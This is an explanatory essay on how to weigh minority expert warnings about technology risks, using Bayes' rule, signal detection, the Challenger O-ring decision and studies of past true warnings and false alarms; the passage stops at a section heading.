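# Minority expert warnings about technology risks: how to weigh them and when to act

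## What a minority warning is and why it is hard to judge

A minority warning is a claim of serious future harm, made by qualified people, that most of their peers or most of the public do not accept or do not act on. Some have been right. Engineers warned that Japan's nuclear industry was vulnerable to natural disasters well before the Fukushima earthquake and tsunami of 2011, and experts said New Orleans was vulnerable to flooding before Hurricane Katrina in 2005. MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings* gives both examples and notes that plenty of dire-sounding warnings turn out to be unfounded. People who receive a new warning have to decide what to do before anyone knows whether it is right.

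Much of the careful thinking about warnings comes from fields that issue them routinely, such as intelligence analysis and weather forecasting. Their lessons also apply to technology, with one large reservation. A tornado forecaster soon learns whether a warning was right and gets many more chances to improve, while someone who warns about a new technology may wait decades to find out and get only one try.

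### Warnings and forecasts

There is no common definition of a warning, and Anticipation Hub's *Warnings as Social Processes* suggests that one may not be needed, given how hard it is to tell a warning from an alarm, a forecast or a prediction. But the difference between a warning and a forecast matters to someone who must decide whether to act. A forecast succeeds if it leaves people better informed about how likely an event is, while a warning also calls on them to do something. *Warn-on-Forecast*, from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, defines a weather warning as an urgent call for the public to act. Solomon's *Warnings* (1995), a short paper for the research organisation RAND, likewise says that a warning consists of notice of a danger and advice on how to reduce one's exposure to it.

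*A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) divides the contents of a warning more finely, into claims about knowledge, relevance and action. An engineer warning about a dam might claim that the wall is cracking (knowledge), that a town the listener is responsible for lies below it (relevance), and that the operator should lower the water this week (action). A listener can accept that the wall is cracking and still reject the remedy, and many disputes over warnings are about only one of these claims.

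Who receives the message matters too. Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, reviewed some sixty years of definitions from American intelligence work and proposed that a warning is an explicit communication meant to persuade decision-makers of a threat and prompt an informed decision. He quotes an axiom of Cynthia Grabo, an early scholar of the subject, that no warning exists until the policymaker has received it and knows that he has been warned. By that test, a worrying memo left in a filing cabinet is not a warning. Meyer and Otto (2016), in *How to warn*, similarly distinguish actual warnings from signs or indications. This distinction is useful when people say after a disaster that the warnings were all there.

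A warning must also come in time. Proctor cites a former US intelligence officer's remark that "warning that comes too late is not warning, it is entertainment", but he adds that warning too early gives the person who warns a reputation for crying wolf. He advises against fixed time limits. Whether a warning is timely depends on how fast the threat grows and when the people in charge make their decisions. For emerging technologies, decisions about research and budgets may come years before the harm, so warnings often have to come while the evidence is still thin.

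The call to act invites suspicion. Meyer (2020), in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, observes that officials hear warnings all the time, usually attached to requests for money, and are trained to look for the interest behind the claim. A warning also shifts some responsibility onto its recipients, as the University of Bath's *Do Warnings Work?* points out, and they may read it as the sender's way of deflecting blame.

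### Three situations that people confuse

"Nobody listened to the experts" can describe quite different states of affairs.

Sometimes most of the experts in a field disagree with the warner. Richard Clarke, a former chief counter-terrorism adviser on the US National Security Council, said at an event covered by MIT News that decision-makers respond in such cases by asking which other experts believe the warning. The question is fair because experts in the same field do contradict each other, as Meyer notes, and an official cannot follow all of them. The majority's disagreement is evidence against the warning, but how strong it is depends on whether they examined the data or simply dismissed the warning.

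In other cases the experts largely agree, but the public or the responsible officials carry on anyway. Climate scientists have been in this position for decades. The engineers whose objections managers overrode before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 were in a similar position within a single organisation. This kind of inaction is much weaker evidence about whether the danger is real, since those who fail to act may never have weighed the evidence and may have other reasons, such as cost.

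It also happens that experts share a worry in private and stay quiet. Meyer's example is Britain in early 2020, where, according to a Reuters investigation he cites, scientists did not put their fears about the new coronavirus forcefully to the government. One of them, Jonathan Ball, said later that perhaps some of them should have gone on the BBC and told people to be petrified, but that none of them had thought it constructive. An outsider who looked for alarm among scientists would have found little, and could easily have mistaken their reticence for a judgement that the risk was small. (Ball was speaking with hindsight, as he said himself.)

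One subject can contain more than one of these situations. Most climate scientists think warming is dangerous, but Clarke's own prediction at the MIT event, 6 to 9 metres of sea level rise by 2050 or 2075, was far above mainstream estimates. Anyone who defends that prediction by recalling how long the world ignored climate scientists is treating a minority claim as if most experts supported it. The opposite mistake is to assume that experts reject a warning because officials have not acted on it.

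### Four outcomes and one trade-off

However a warning arises, it ends in one of four ways.

| | People act in time | People do not act in time |
|---|---|---|
| **The warning is true** | They prevent or reduce the harm, and pay for the measures | Missed warning (a false negative): the harm arrives and nobody is ready |
| **The warning is false** | False alarm (a false positive) at full cost: they pay for measures they did not need | False alarm at little cost: life goes on |

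A missed warning is a true warning that nobody acted on in time, and a false alarm is a warning of a harm that was not real. Solomon noted that people grow used to warnings, so even a false alarm that everyone dismisses makes the next warner's job harder.

A warning that people acted on can be hard to classify afterward. If no harm follows, either the measures worked or there was nothing to prevent, and the two can look the same from outside. People do not always wait to find out which is true before judging the response. The swine flu of 2009 proved much milder than expected, and critics accused the British government of overreacting. Meyer lists the memory of that episode among the reasons European officials may have underestimated the coronavirus in 2020.

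Since nobody can know in advance which row a warning belongs in, a decision-maker needs some standard for how much evidence is enough. With a looser standard, they will miss fewer true warnings but act on more false alarms. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, explain this trade-off with signal detection theory, a method for studying how people pick real signals out of noise. If every warning could be scored by the weight of evidence behind it, true warnings would score higher on average than false ones, but the two groups would overlap, so any cut-off would put some warnings on the wrong side.

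In an invented example, the scores of false warnings follow a normal curve with an average of 0, and those of true warnings follow one with an average of 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. A decision-maker who acts only on scores above 1 misses 50% of the true warnings and acts on 16% of the false ones. If she lowers the cut-off to 0, she misses only 16% of the true warnings but acts on 50% of the false ones. If ten warnings in a hundred are true, she catches three or four more of those ten with the lower cut-off, but she also acts on about 31 more false alarms, or nine for each extra true warning. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the harm would be and how much the measures would cost. Better evidence would reduce both kinds of error. If the averages were 2 apart instead of 1, she could set the cut-off halfway between them and would miss only 16% of the true warnings and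 act on only 16% of the false ones.

The US National Weather Service seems to have made this trade in the other direction. After the tornadoes of spring 2011, especially the one that struck Joplin, Missouri, people called for fewer false alarms. Brooks and Correia found that the share of tornadoes forecasters warned of before they began fell from 70% in 2011 to about 50% in 2013–2016. The share of warnings that proved false also fell, but by less, and the forecasters' underlying skill hardly changed. The researchers conclude that forecasters had started to demand more evidence before they warned, although part of the drop came from the service cutting the usual length of a warning from 45 minutes to 30. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, saw the same decline and could not establish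 its cause, but they report that the academic literature favours the higher standard of evidence as the explanation.

Even a competent warner can often be wrong. The service's official targets are a detection rate of at least 72% and a false-alarm rate of no more than 71% of warnings. According to Bewley and colleagues, the service met the false-alarm target in nine of the twelve years after 2011 but repeatedly missed the detection target.

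A decision-maker can also wait and learn more. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a study that revisits the attack on Pearl Harbor, treats the choice between raising the alarm now and waiting for a clearer picture as part of the analyst's problem. Waiting may improve the evidence, but it leaves less time to respond.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

To apply any standard, one needs an estimate of how likely the warning is to be true, and a way to revise the estimate as evidence arrives. Bayes' rule supplies the revision. In its simplest form it reads:

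**new odds = starting odds × likelihood ratio**

The starting odds are the odds that a warning is true before anyone considers its evidence. They come from how often similar past warnings proved true, which is hard to establish. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the warning is true than if it is false.

This example applies the figures from a medical test in Arbital's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* to a warning. Suppose that one in five warnings of a certain kind has proved true, so the starting odds are 1:4. An experiment then gives the result that the warner predicted. That result has a 90% chance if the warning is true and a 30% chance if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3. The new odds are 1:4 × 3:1 = 3:4, which makes the probability 3/(3 + 4), or about 43%. The evidence has more than doubled the probability from 20%, but the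 warning is still more likely to be false than true.

Only the ratio of the two chances matters, so chances of 60% and 20% would have had the same effect. A result that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind.

### What neglect proves

Warners who feel unheard like to compare themselves to Cassandra, the Trojan princess in Greek myth who could foresee the future but whom Apollo cursed so that nobody would believe her. They like the comparison to Galileo even better. The astrophysicist Mario Livio, who wrote a book about Galileo, called that comparison a logical fallacy in an interview for Scientific American, *How Galileo Battled the Science Deniers of His Time*. Galileo "was right because he was right", he said, and most people who speak against the mainstream are wrong. In *They laughed at Galileo* (2008), a physicist who blogs at the University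 of Richmond repeated Carl Sagan's reminder that people also laughed at Bozo the Clown. He could think of hardly any modern case in which the establishment ridiculed a lone genius who was right.

By Bayes' rule, neglect raises the odds that a warning is true only if people neglect true warnings more often than false ones, and an unheeded warner can't simply assume that they do. If competent colleagues have tested the claim and rejected it, the odds should go down, because such people presumably reject false claims more often than true ones. If officials shelve a warning because the remedy would mean higher taxes, they would probably have shelved it whether or not it was true, so their neglect is little or no evidence either way.

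Experts are sometimes ignored for reasons that have no bearing on whether they are right, and some of them are right. Clarke listed several causes. People discount disasters that have never happened in their memory, and they dislike remedies that conflict with their politics. Responsibility can also be shared among so many people that nobody acts, as at the credit agency Equifax, where by Clarke's account a data scientist repeatedly told the firm that hackers could get in. Clarke also listed lack of consensus, but it only partly belongs with these causes, because other experts' doubts do have some bearing on whether a warning is true.

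Meyer's work suggests that the warners are also partly at fault. He and his colleagues studied cases from Rwanda in 1994 to Crimea in 2014, and concluded that writers on the subject tend to overestimate how many warnings there were and underestimate how hard it is to warn persuasively. Many of the warnings they found were vague or hedged. But a badly put warning can still be true. Judging a warning is difficult because the fact that people ignore it is no reason to believe it, and often no reason to disbelieve it, so somebody has to examine the warning itself.

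The order of the steps matters. The first step is to restate the warning as claims that others can check, and the second is to estimate the starting odds from the record of similar warnings, before the details of the case can sway anyone. Then one can judge the people who warn and find out what the experts who disagree with them dispute. The next step is to ask why the warning is going unheeded. It may threaten a present gain, or a company or agency may be working to discredit it. Once the decision-maker has a probability, they can ask how likely the harm must be before a particular measure is worth its cost (the action threshold), and then how to get people to take the measure. The same steps can be used for warnings about advanced AI.

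## Turning a warning into claims that can be checked

A warning usually arrives as a mixture of observation, inference and advice, and a warner who is frightened or in a hurry may not have separated them. Before asking how likely the warning is, the person judging it should write down:

- the mechanism, meaning the steps by which the harm would come about
- the conditions under which that mechanism operates
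- the scale of the harm
- its timing
- the measure proposed, in enough detail that someone could carry it out and cost it
- an observation that would count against the warning

The last item is easy to leave out, but the claims can't be tested without it. Under Bayes' rule, a result can raise the odds that a warning is correct only if the opposite result would have lowered them. So a warner who can't name any result that would lower their confidence has no grounds for letting new results raise it.

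### Chains of steps and alternative routes

Most mechanisms are chains of steps that must all happen, so the harm can be unlikely even when each step is at least as likely as not. Suppose the first step has a probability of 0.8, the second has a probability of 0.5 if the first happens, and the third has a probability of 0.5 if the first two happen. The probability of the harm is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2.

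Judging each step separately also helps show where research would be worthwhile. If an experiment raised the estimate for the second step to 0.9, the total would rise to 0.36, and if it lowered that estimate to 0.1, the total would fall to 0.04.

The probability given to each step should assume that the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose a machine has a main seal and a back-up, each of which fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, both seals fail together once in a hundred uses. But if cold weather weakens both, so that the back-up fails half the time when the main seal has failed, they fail together once in twenty. People can also abuse the method by splitting a warning into many steps and refusing to give any of them more than 0.9. Ten steps at 0.9 multiply to about 0.35, even when some of them deserve 0.99.

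Harm may also arrive by several routes. If three independent routes each have a probability of 0.2, the chance that at least one leads to harm is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. If a critic shows that one of them is impossible, the chance falls only to 36%.

In 1988, for example, NASA invited the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell to study some of the space shuttle's subsystems, and she chose the tiles that protected it from heat on re-entry, as she recounts in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*. In 2003 a piece of foam struck the shuttle Columbia's wing during launch, damaging a part of the wing's edge that she had not analysed, and the shuttle broke up on re-entry. Proof that the tiles were sound would therefore not have shown that re-entry was safe.

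A warner can misuse this point, because they can always propose another route. Each route needs its own mechanism and test, and a route proposed only after the previous one has failed deserves some suspicion.

### The Challenger warning

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA by teleconference not to launch Challenger the next morning. Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson argued hardest. The boosters consisted of segments, and at each joint two rubber O-rings, a primary and a back-up, kept hot gas from escaping. Just after ignition, pressure inside the booster flexed the joint open slightly, and the primary ring had to seal before the gap grew too wide.

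Boisjoly told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that cold would harden the rubber ring and thicken the grease around it, so the ring would seal more slowly. He compared it to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. If gas got past the primary ring, the joint depended on the back-up ring sealing in time. Another Thiokol engineer, Brian Russell, had told NASA in August 1985 that the back-up would seal in the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, was less likely to seal between 170 and 330 milliseconds, and had only a slight chance of sealing after that.

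The engineers' warning can be rewritten as a checklist, though they did not present it as one. The last row comes from their listeners' objections.

| Item | The Thiokol engineers' warning |
|---|---|
| Mechanism | Cold slows the primary ring, gas gets past it, and the joint opens before the back-up can seal |
| Conditions | O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight |
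| Scale | Loss of the shuttle and its crew |
| Timing | At launch the next morning, with air at a forecast 26 to 29°F |
| Measure | Do not launch with the O-rings below 53°F |
| Evidence against | Cold joints that seal cleanly, or equal damage on warm flights |

Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, had some evidence of the kind in the last row. Gas had leaked past a primary ring on a flight in October 1985, when the ring was at 75°F. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter of NASA's history of Marshall, reports that four boosters fired on test stands at 47 to 52°F had not leaked. The engineers answered that workers had packed the putty in the test boosters in a way they could not use on flight boosters. Boisjoly added that the leak on the coldest flight, in January 1985 at 53°F, had been much worse than the one at 75°F and had left the grease jet black.

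Thompson had also run a bench test. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), who wrote their paper with Boisjoly, report that Thompson squeezed an O-ring between two plates and then drew the plates slightly apart. At 100°F the ring kept contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes. But when someone on the call asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

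The proposed measure, a 53°F minimum launch temperature, was easier to attack than the mechanism. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that the limit might keep the shuttle on the ground until April. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, could see why NASA disputed 53°F, but not how it could accept a launch below 40°F, which he understood to be the lowest temperature at which the booster was supposedly qualified to fly. Doubts about the 53°F limit were not evidence that launching at 29°F was safe, and a 40°F limit would also have stopped the launch.

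### The flights left off the plot

The Presidential Commission found that the managers had looked at temperature only for the seven flights on which O-rings were damaged. These flights were spread between 53°F and 75°F, with no obvious pattern. The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley examined the mistake in a 1989 paper, *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*. According to its introduction, which Cherry reprints for statistics students in *Challenger*, people had left out the undamaged flights because they thought those flights gave no information about the effect of temperature.

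In fact the comparison depends on them. By the commission's count, the rings suffered damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all four flights at 63°F or below. A table by the statistician Simonoff (1999) covers 23 flights, one fewer than the commission counted, and seven of them had damage. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among those seven is 35 in 8,855, or about 1 in 250. (That overstates the case a little, because the choice to look at the coldest four comes after seeing the data.)

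Dalal and his colleagues went further and used the data available before the launch to estimate the risk of a disaster. They related O-ring damage to temperature using logistic regression, which estimates how the chance of an event changes with another variable, and combined the result with an assessment of how damage could lead to failure. At 31°F, the temperature they used for the launch, they estimated at least a 13% probability that a booster joint would fail catastrophically. Waiting until it was 60°F would have reduced that probability to about 2%. Both estimates are uncertain, especially the first, because 31°F is 22 degrees below the lowest temperature in the data.

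The engineers may not have been able to draw the full plot that night. Edward Tufte, a well-known writer on the display of data, blamed them for not drawing it and claimed that nobody would have dared to launch if they had. Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers had calculated O-ring temperatures for only two flights. In September 1985 Boisjoly had asked for the air temperatures at earlier launches, along with much other data, and received none of it. He co-authored the reply to Tufte and had an obvious interest in that defence, but *The Challenger Accident* also describes a discussion that narrowed to two flights. NASA did not encourage this kind of analysis either. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, the agency's former head of reliability, as saying that "statistics don't count for anything."

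### Who had to prove what

Before a normal launch, Thiokol had to show NASA that its boosters were ready. Boisjoly testified that this time the engineers had to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe to launch. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, had presented the initial recommendation not to launch. During a break in the call, a senior colleague told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and he changed his mind. He explained to the commission that "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work."

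The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that nobody could have proved all the seals would fail, because five of them did not. Even on the estimate by Dalal and his colleagues, a launch at 31°F could have had up to an 87% chance of avoiding this kind of failure.

Marshall's managers denied that they had reversed the burden of proof. George Hardy, their most senior engineer on the call, had said he was appalled by Thiokol's reasoning but would not launch against its advice. Russell, on Thiokol's side, thought the meeting was much like an ordinary readiness review. But two Marshall employees remarked on the reversal that night, and their remarks carry more weight than what either side said after the accident. William Riehl wrote in his notes, "did you ever expect to see MSFC want to fly when MTI-Wasatch didn't?" (MSFC is Marshall and MTI-Wasatch is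 Thiokol's Utah plant.) Cecil Houston told a Thiokol colleague he was surprised, because Marshall was usually the more cautious of the two.

In its final message before the Challenger launch, Thiokol called the temperature data inconclusive. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people aboard died. Inconclusive data meant waiting if the company had to prove the launch safe, but going ahead if it had to prove the launch unsafe. So whoever writes down a warning should also write down who has to prove what, and how strong the proof must be.

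### How damage came to count as normal

NASA had years of evidence that the joints did not work as designed. Mulloy told the commission that when he took over the project in 1982, nobody expected hot gas to erode the O-rings, although it had already eroded one by 0.053 inches on the second flight. By 1984 Marshall was reporting that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most and that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of about 5%. In April 1985 a ring in a different type of joint, at the booster's nozzle, lost 0.171 inches. Mulloy responded with a launch constraint, a formal requirement to deal with the problem before the next flight, and then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's.

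The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She meant that production pressure, poor communication and workplace culture gradually make departures from an organisation's norms part of how it works. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that the commission's report had led her to expect "amoral, calculating managers" who broke the rules. In the archives, she found instead that NASA had a clear procedure for making decisions and consistently followed it. Its engineers could examine the seals only after a flight, when they would work out what had gone wrong and fix it. The shuttle kept coming back, so the fixes seemed to work, and people came to see the remaining damage as an acceptable risk.

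They had some reason to be confident. A chart in NASA's record of the hearings lists erosion in only 6 of 171 joints of the type that later failed, and the primary ring had still sealed in every joint examined. But safe flights are weak evidence that a risk is small. If each flight had a 1 in 50 chance of disaster, there would still be a 62% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. Feynman compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving one round does not make the next any safer.

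One defence is to decide in advance how much damage would be too much. Marshall's experience suggests this is not enough by itself. The manager who imposed the launch constraint could also waive it, and the senior officials who made the final launch decision did not know it existed.

### How clear the case was at the time

*The Challenger Accident* objects that the investigators "tended to read history backwards" and ignored the favourable test results. It is NASA's own account and sympathetic to Marshall, but the objection has merit. Vaughan, who had no such loyalty, also concluded that the engineers lacked enough data to persuade the managers. Cold was one of several possible causes of the seal damage. The damage had appeared in different joints and at different places around them, the makers had changed the putty, and technicians had raised the pressure used to test the seals, which could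 push a ring out of position. Because of hindsight bias, people who know how the flight ended tend to exaggerate how plainly the evidence pointed to cold.

Documents written before the accident are a partial safeguard, since nobody could have adjusted them to fit the outcome. In a July 1985 memo, Boisjoly told Lund that a failure like the one in April could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order" if it happened in a joint between booster segments. A briefing prepared after the cold flight of January 1985 concluded that low temperature had made a leak more likely, although it still called the condition acceptable. By the time the briefing reached NASA's top level of review, its 18 pages had been cut to one chart, and the resulting report did not mention temperature. The engineers had good reason to suspect cold before the launch, but they had no proof.

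The engineers also argued for less than they believed. According to Robison and colleagues, they thought that no shuttle should fly at any temperature until someone had found and fixed the fault, but they had lost that argument in August 1985, when NASA decided to keep flying during the redesign. So they argued only that Challenger should not fly outside the range of past experience. Their listeners attacked a stronger claim, that cold caused the leaks. The leak at 75°F was a fair objection to that claim, but not to the claim about past experience. It also supported the engineers' broader worry, because it showed that the seals could fail even in warm weather. Asking warners exactly which claim they are making can expose this kind of confusion.

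### When the harm itself cannot be tested

Nobody could know for certain what would happen in a launch at 29°F without launching. Many warnings about new technologies, including some about advanced AI, have the same problem. But people can still look for effects that the mechanism should produce before the disaster. If cold slows the seals, then cold flights that return safely should show more signs of leaking gas than warm ones, and anyone with the full flight record could have checked this. It is best to write down such a prediction, and what result would count as its failure, before looking.

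It may also be possible to test a smaller version of the mechanism, as Thompson did with plates, but such tests can mislead. The plates reproduced the springiness of the rubber but not the gas pressure that may have helped push the ring into place. The ring did badly on the bench at 75°F, yet most warm-weather flights came back without damage to these joints. Mulloy relied on a different small test, in which an O-ring sealed at 30°F. When Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked whether the ring had been in an actual joint, he said it had not. Thompson's test may have made the danger look greater than it was, and Mulloy's may have made it look smaller. It helps to ask which steps of the mechanism a small-scale test reproduces and which it leaves out.

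The absence of early signs counts against a warning only to the extent that the warning predicted them. Suppose that small accidents have a 60% chance of occurring within five years if a warning is true, and a 10% chance if it is false. Five years without an accident then have a likelihood ratio of 40/90, or about 0.44, which would lower starting odds of 1:4 to 1:9, or a probability of 20% to 10%. If the mechanism would give no sign until the disaster itself, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1:4. Experts who believe their warning is of this kind should say so when they first give it, because the same claim made after five quiet years will sound like an excuse.

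## What past warnings show about the odds

Setting starting odds from experience takes a list of similar warnings, drawn up without regard to how they ended, and a verdict on each. Weather forecasters have both for tornado warnings in the United States. *False alarms and close calls*, a paper on how accurate such warnings are, gives the national false-alarm rate for 2003 as 0.76. About one warning in four came true, which makes the starting odds roughly 1:3. (The paper argues that even this figure misstates the number of actual false alarms.)

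Nobody keeps a record like that for warnings about technology, most of which give no date by which the harm must appear. Two attempts have been made to study past warnings systematically, but people cite their results for stronger claims than they can support.

### Lists chosen by how they ended

People who want others to heed a warning often cite earlier ones that proved true, such as those about asbestos, leaded petrol or the Challenger launch. Such a list cannot show how often warnings prove true, because it leaves out the ones that came to nothing. This is selection bias, and NASA's managers made a similar mistake when they looked only at the flights with damaged O-rings.

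Suppose the list has 20 vindicated warnings. It would look the same whether experts had issued 25 warnings of that kind in all, of which 80% were true, or 2,000, of which 1% were true.

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published the first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, a well-known collection of cases, all of them missed warnings. Hansen and Tickner recount in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), a chapter of the second volume, that the editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary but received none they thought suitable. The collection is still useful for learning how people miss warnings, but it can't be used to estimate how often warnings are true.

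Other writers have made the opposite selection. *Health Scares*, a review of research on public alarms, draws on studies of unfounded concerns and unexplained reactions, with examples from water fluoridation to wind turbine infrasound. Someone who estimated the odds from those studies would conclude that almost every warning is false, and would also be wrong about some of the cases. The review lists hormone replacement therapy among its scares, but Hansen and Tickner count its link with breast cancer as a real risk.

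### Mazur's 31 health warnings

*True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), by the engineer and sociologist Allan Mazur, came closer to a fair sample by using cases that someone else had chosen before the outcomes were clear. In the 1970s, Edward Lawless and his team gathered more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news about a technology alarmed part of the public, and they studied 45 of these in detail. Lawless, whose book came out in 1977, meant the 45 to be representative, but he followed no strict rule in choosing them and left out workplace hazards and routine accidents.

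Mazur studied 31 public health warnings from 1948 to 1971. They included alarms about thalidomide, asbestos, birth control pills, X-rays and the sweetener cyclamate, according to Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004) and the publisher's record for Mazur's book. A grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, matches the study and describes a two-stage plan to re-evaluate the old cases with hindsight, then search them for hallmarks that separate true warnings from false ones.

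Mazur first judged whether thirty years of further research had borne out each warning. He then coded features that people could have seen at the time, including the source of the first alarm, the biases of its main sponsors and the kind of news coverage it received. He judged 18 of the warnings (58%) true and 13 false.

*True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of the book in the magazine *Resources*, summarises the hallmarks of true warnings. Warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from a government agency or a citizens' group. They were also more often true when they arose on their own than when the news was already full of other health scares, plausibly because a frightened public and a busy press pick up weak claims they would otherwise ignore. The amount of coverage made no difference. Warnings that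 journalists or campaigners had pushed hard were as likely to be true as those that got routine treatment, so hype had a likelihood ratio of about 1.

Warnings from scientists working in a conventional way at an orthodox institution proved true more than twice as often as warnings from officials or advocates. If each group had issued half the warnings, a ratio of exactly two would mean that about 77% of the scientists' warnings and 39% of the others were true.

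Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT, in *Silent Spring* (1962), fits this pattern badly. Carson had scientific training, but she was writing as a journalist and a citizen, not reporting her own laboratory research. Her warning also followed other health scares. Her readers remembered a false alarm about weedkiller on cranberries, and they had just learned that thalidomide, a drug given to pregnant women, caused birth defects. Both of Mazur's hallmarks counted against her book, yet DDT did harm wildlife. (Her separate claim about human cancer took much longer to assess, and the International Agency for Research on Cancer rated DDT "probably carcinogenic" in 2015.) Someone who dismissed her because of the hallmarks would have treated them as conclusive, when they can only shift the odds that a warning is right.

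The 58% figure is only a rough guide, partly because it comes from just 31 cases and chance could have shifted it considerably. If the cases were a random sample of similar warnings, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 41% to 74%. But the sample was not random. Lawless collected alarms that had reached the popular press, which excluded warnings that a company filed away or that no journalist found interesting. A reviewer for the library journal Choice, quoted on the publisher's page for Mazur's book, observed that no comparable study exists of warnings that went unheeded and unhyped and later proved true. Mazur also tested the hallmarks on a small number of cases, so they may not hold as well in others.

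### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of the precautionary principle, the rule that lack of full proof is no reason to delay protective measures, say it leads governments to regulate dangers that do not exist. Hansen and Tickner wanted to know how often that had happened. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm.

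They then counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had suspected a risk and taken measures to reduce it, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. They took "high confidence" from the scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where it means 67% to 95%. Bans, restrictions and compulsory labels counted as measures, but a decision to do more research did not. They looked first at reviews by international bodies, then at those by national bodies, and at individual papers if there were no reviews. When expert bodies disagreed, they usually did not count the case as a false alarm.

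Only four cases met the definition. A count of their full list gives this distribution:

| Category | What it means | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | There was a hazard and people or nature were exposed to it | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | The evidence is uncertain or in dispute | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | People raised the alarm but regulators took no action | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
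| Too narrow a definition of risk | The critics considered only one of several dangers | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Risk-risk trade-off | Reducing one risk would raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | Meets both parts of the definition | 4 | Saccharin |

Nitrites are an example of the trade-off category. They can form carcinogens in the body, but they also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. American regulators made bacon producers use less nitrite and add a compound that blocks the carcinogens from forming, rather than banning nitrites. Critics had called the nitrite case one of the great unfounded scares, and Hansen and Tickner reply that it looks more like sensible management of two risks.

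One of the four false alarms concerned saccharin, a sweetener that caused bladder cancer in rats. The United States required a warning label in 1977, but scientists later found that the mechanism in rats appears to be irrelevant to people. Hansen and Tickner argue that the label was still a reasonable decision, because nobody in 1977 could have known this. They say much the same about the 1976 American programme to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.

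The third case concerned Southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected the disease to return and destroy much of the harvest. The blight did return, but it did far less damage than the year before, probably because the weather had changed.

Food irradiation was the fourth. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed producers to irradiate canned bacon in 1963, then withdrew permission in 1968 after a review found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. In the 1980s the FDA reviewed more than 400 toxicology studies and judged only five sound enough to support safety on their own. By then the World Health Organization had concluded that food irradiated at low and moderate doses was safe, and the FDA began to approve it again. Hansen and Tickner limit this verdict to people who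 eat the food, because they found no similar evidence about the workers who irradiate it.

### Cox's objection

The count of four comes from an earlier article, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner's *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox replied the same year in *Regulatory False Positives*. He thought testing the precautionary principle against history was an excellent idea, but objected that the researchers had labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm.

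Cox gave examples of the reasoning he rejected. The researchers treated a risk as real because a company had contaminated its own product, or because nobody knew of a safe level of exposure. They took regulators' deliberately cautious upper limits as true values. They counted assumed exposures, such as children swallowing contaminated soil, as evidence that the feared harm from dioxin was real, and read statistical associations as proof of cause. Cox pointed out that someone using such criteria could classify a non-existent risk as real, and would then find few false alarms however many there were.

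Some entries in the published list support his view. It includes the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although the FDA classes it as "generally recognized as safe". Acid rain is a better example of a real hazard, but the American assessment that Hansen and Tickner rely on found harm to certain sensitive forests, especially spruce and fir at high elevations, and no known harm yet in most others. Under that rule, someone who had warned of dying forests everywhere would count as right.

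The list has errors in both directions. It puts mad cow disease (BSE) and its human form under "the jury is still out", though scientists now widely accept that people caught the disease from infected beef. The human form has killed more than 170 people in Britain.

Mazur's results can be disputed in the same way. Hansen and Tickner attribute seven of the alleged false alarms they reviewed to him, and they do not accept any of the seven as a false alarm. They classify two of them, mercury in fish and monosodium glutamate, as real risks. Counting both as true warnings would raise Mazur's share of true warnings from 58% to 65%, though the case for reclassifying mercury in fish is much stronger than the case for monosodium glutamate.

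### Why 4 in 88 is not a false-alarm rate

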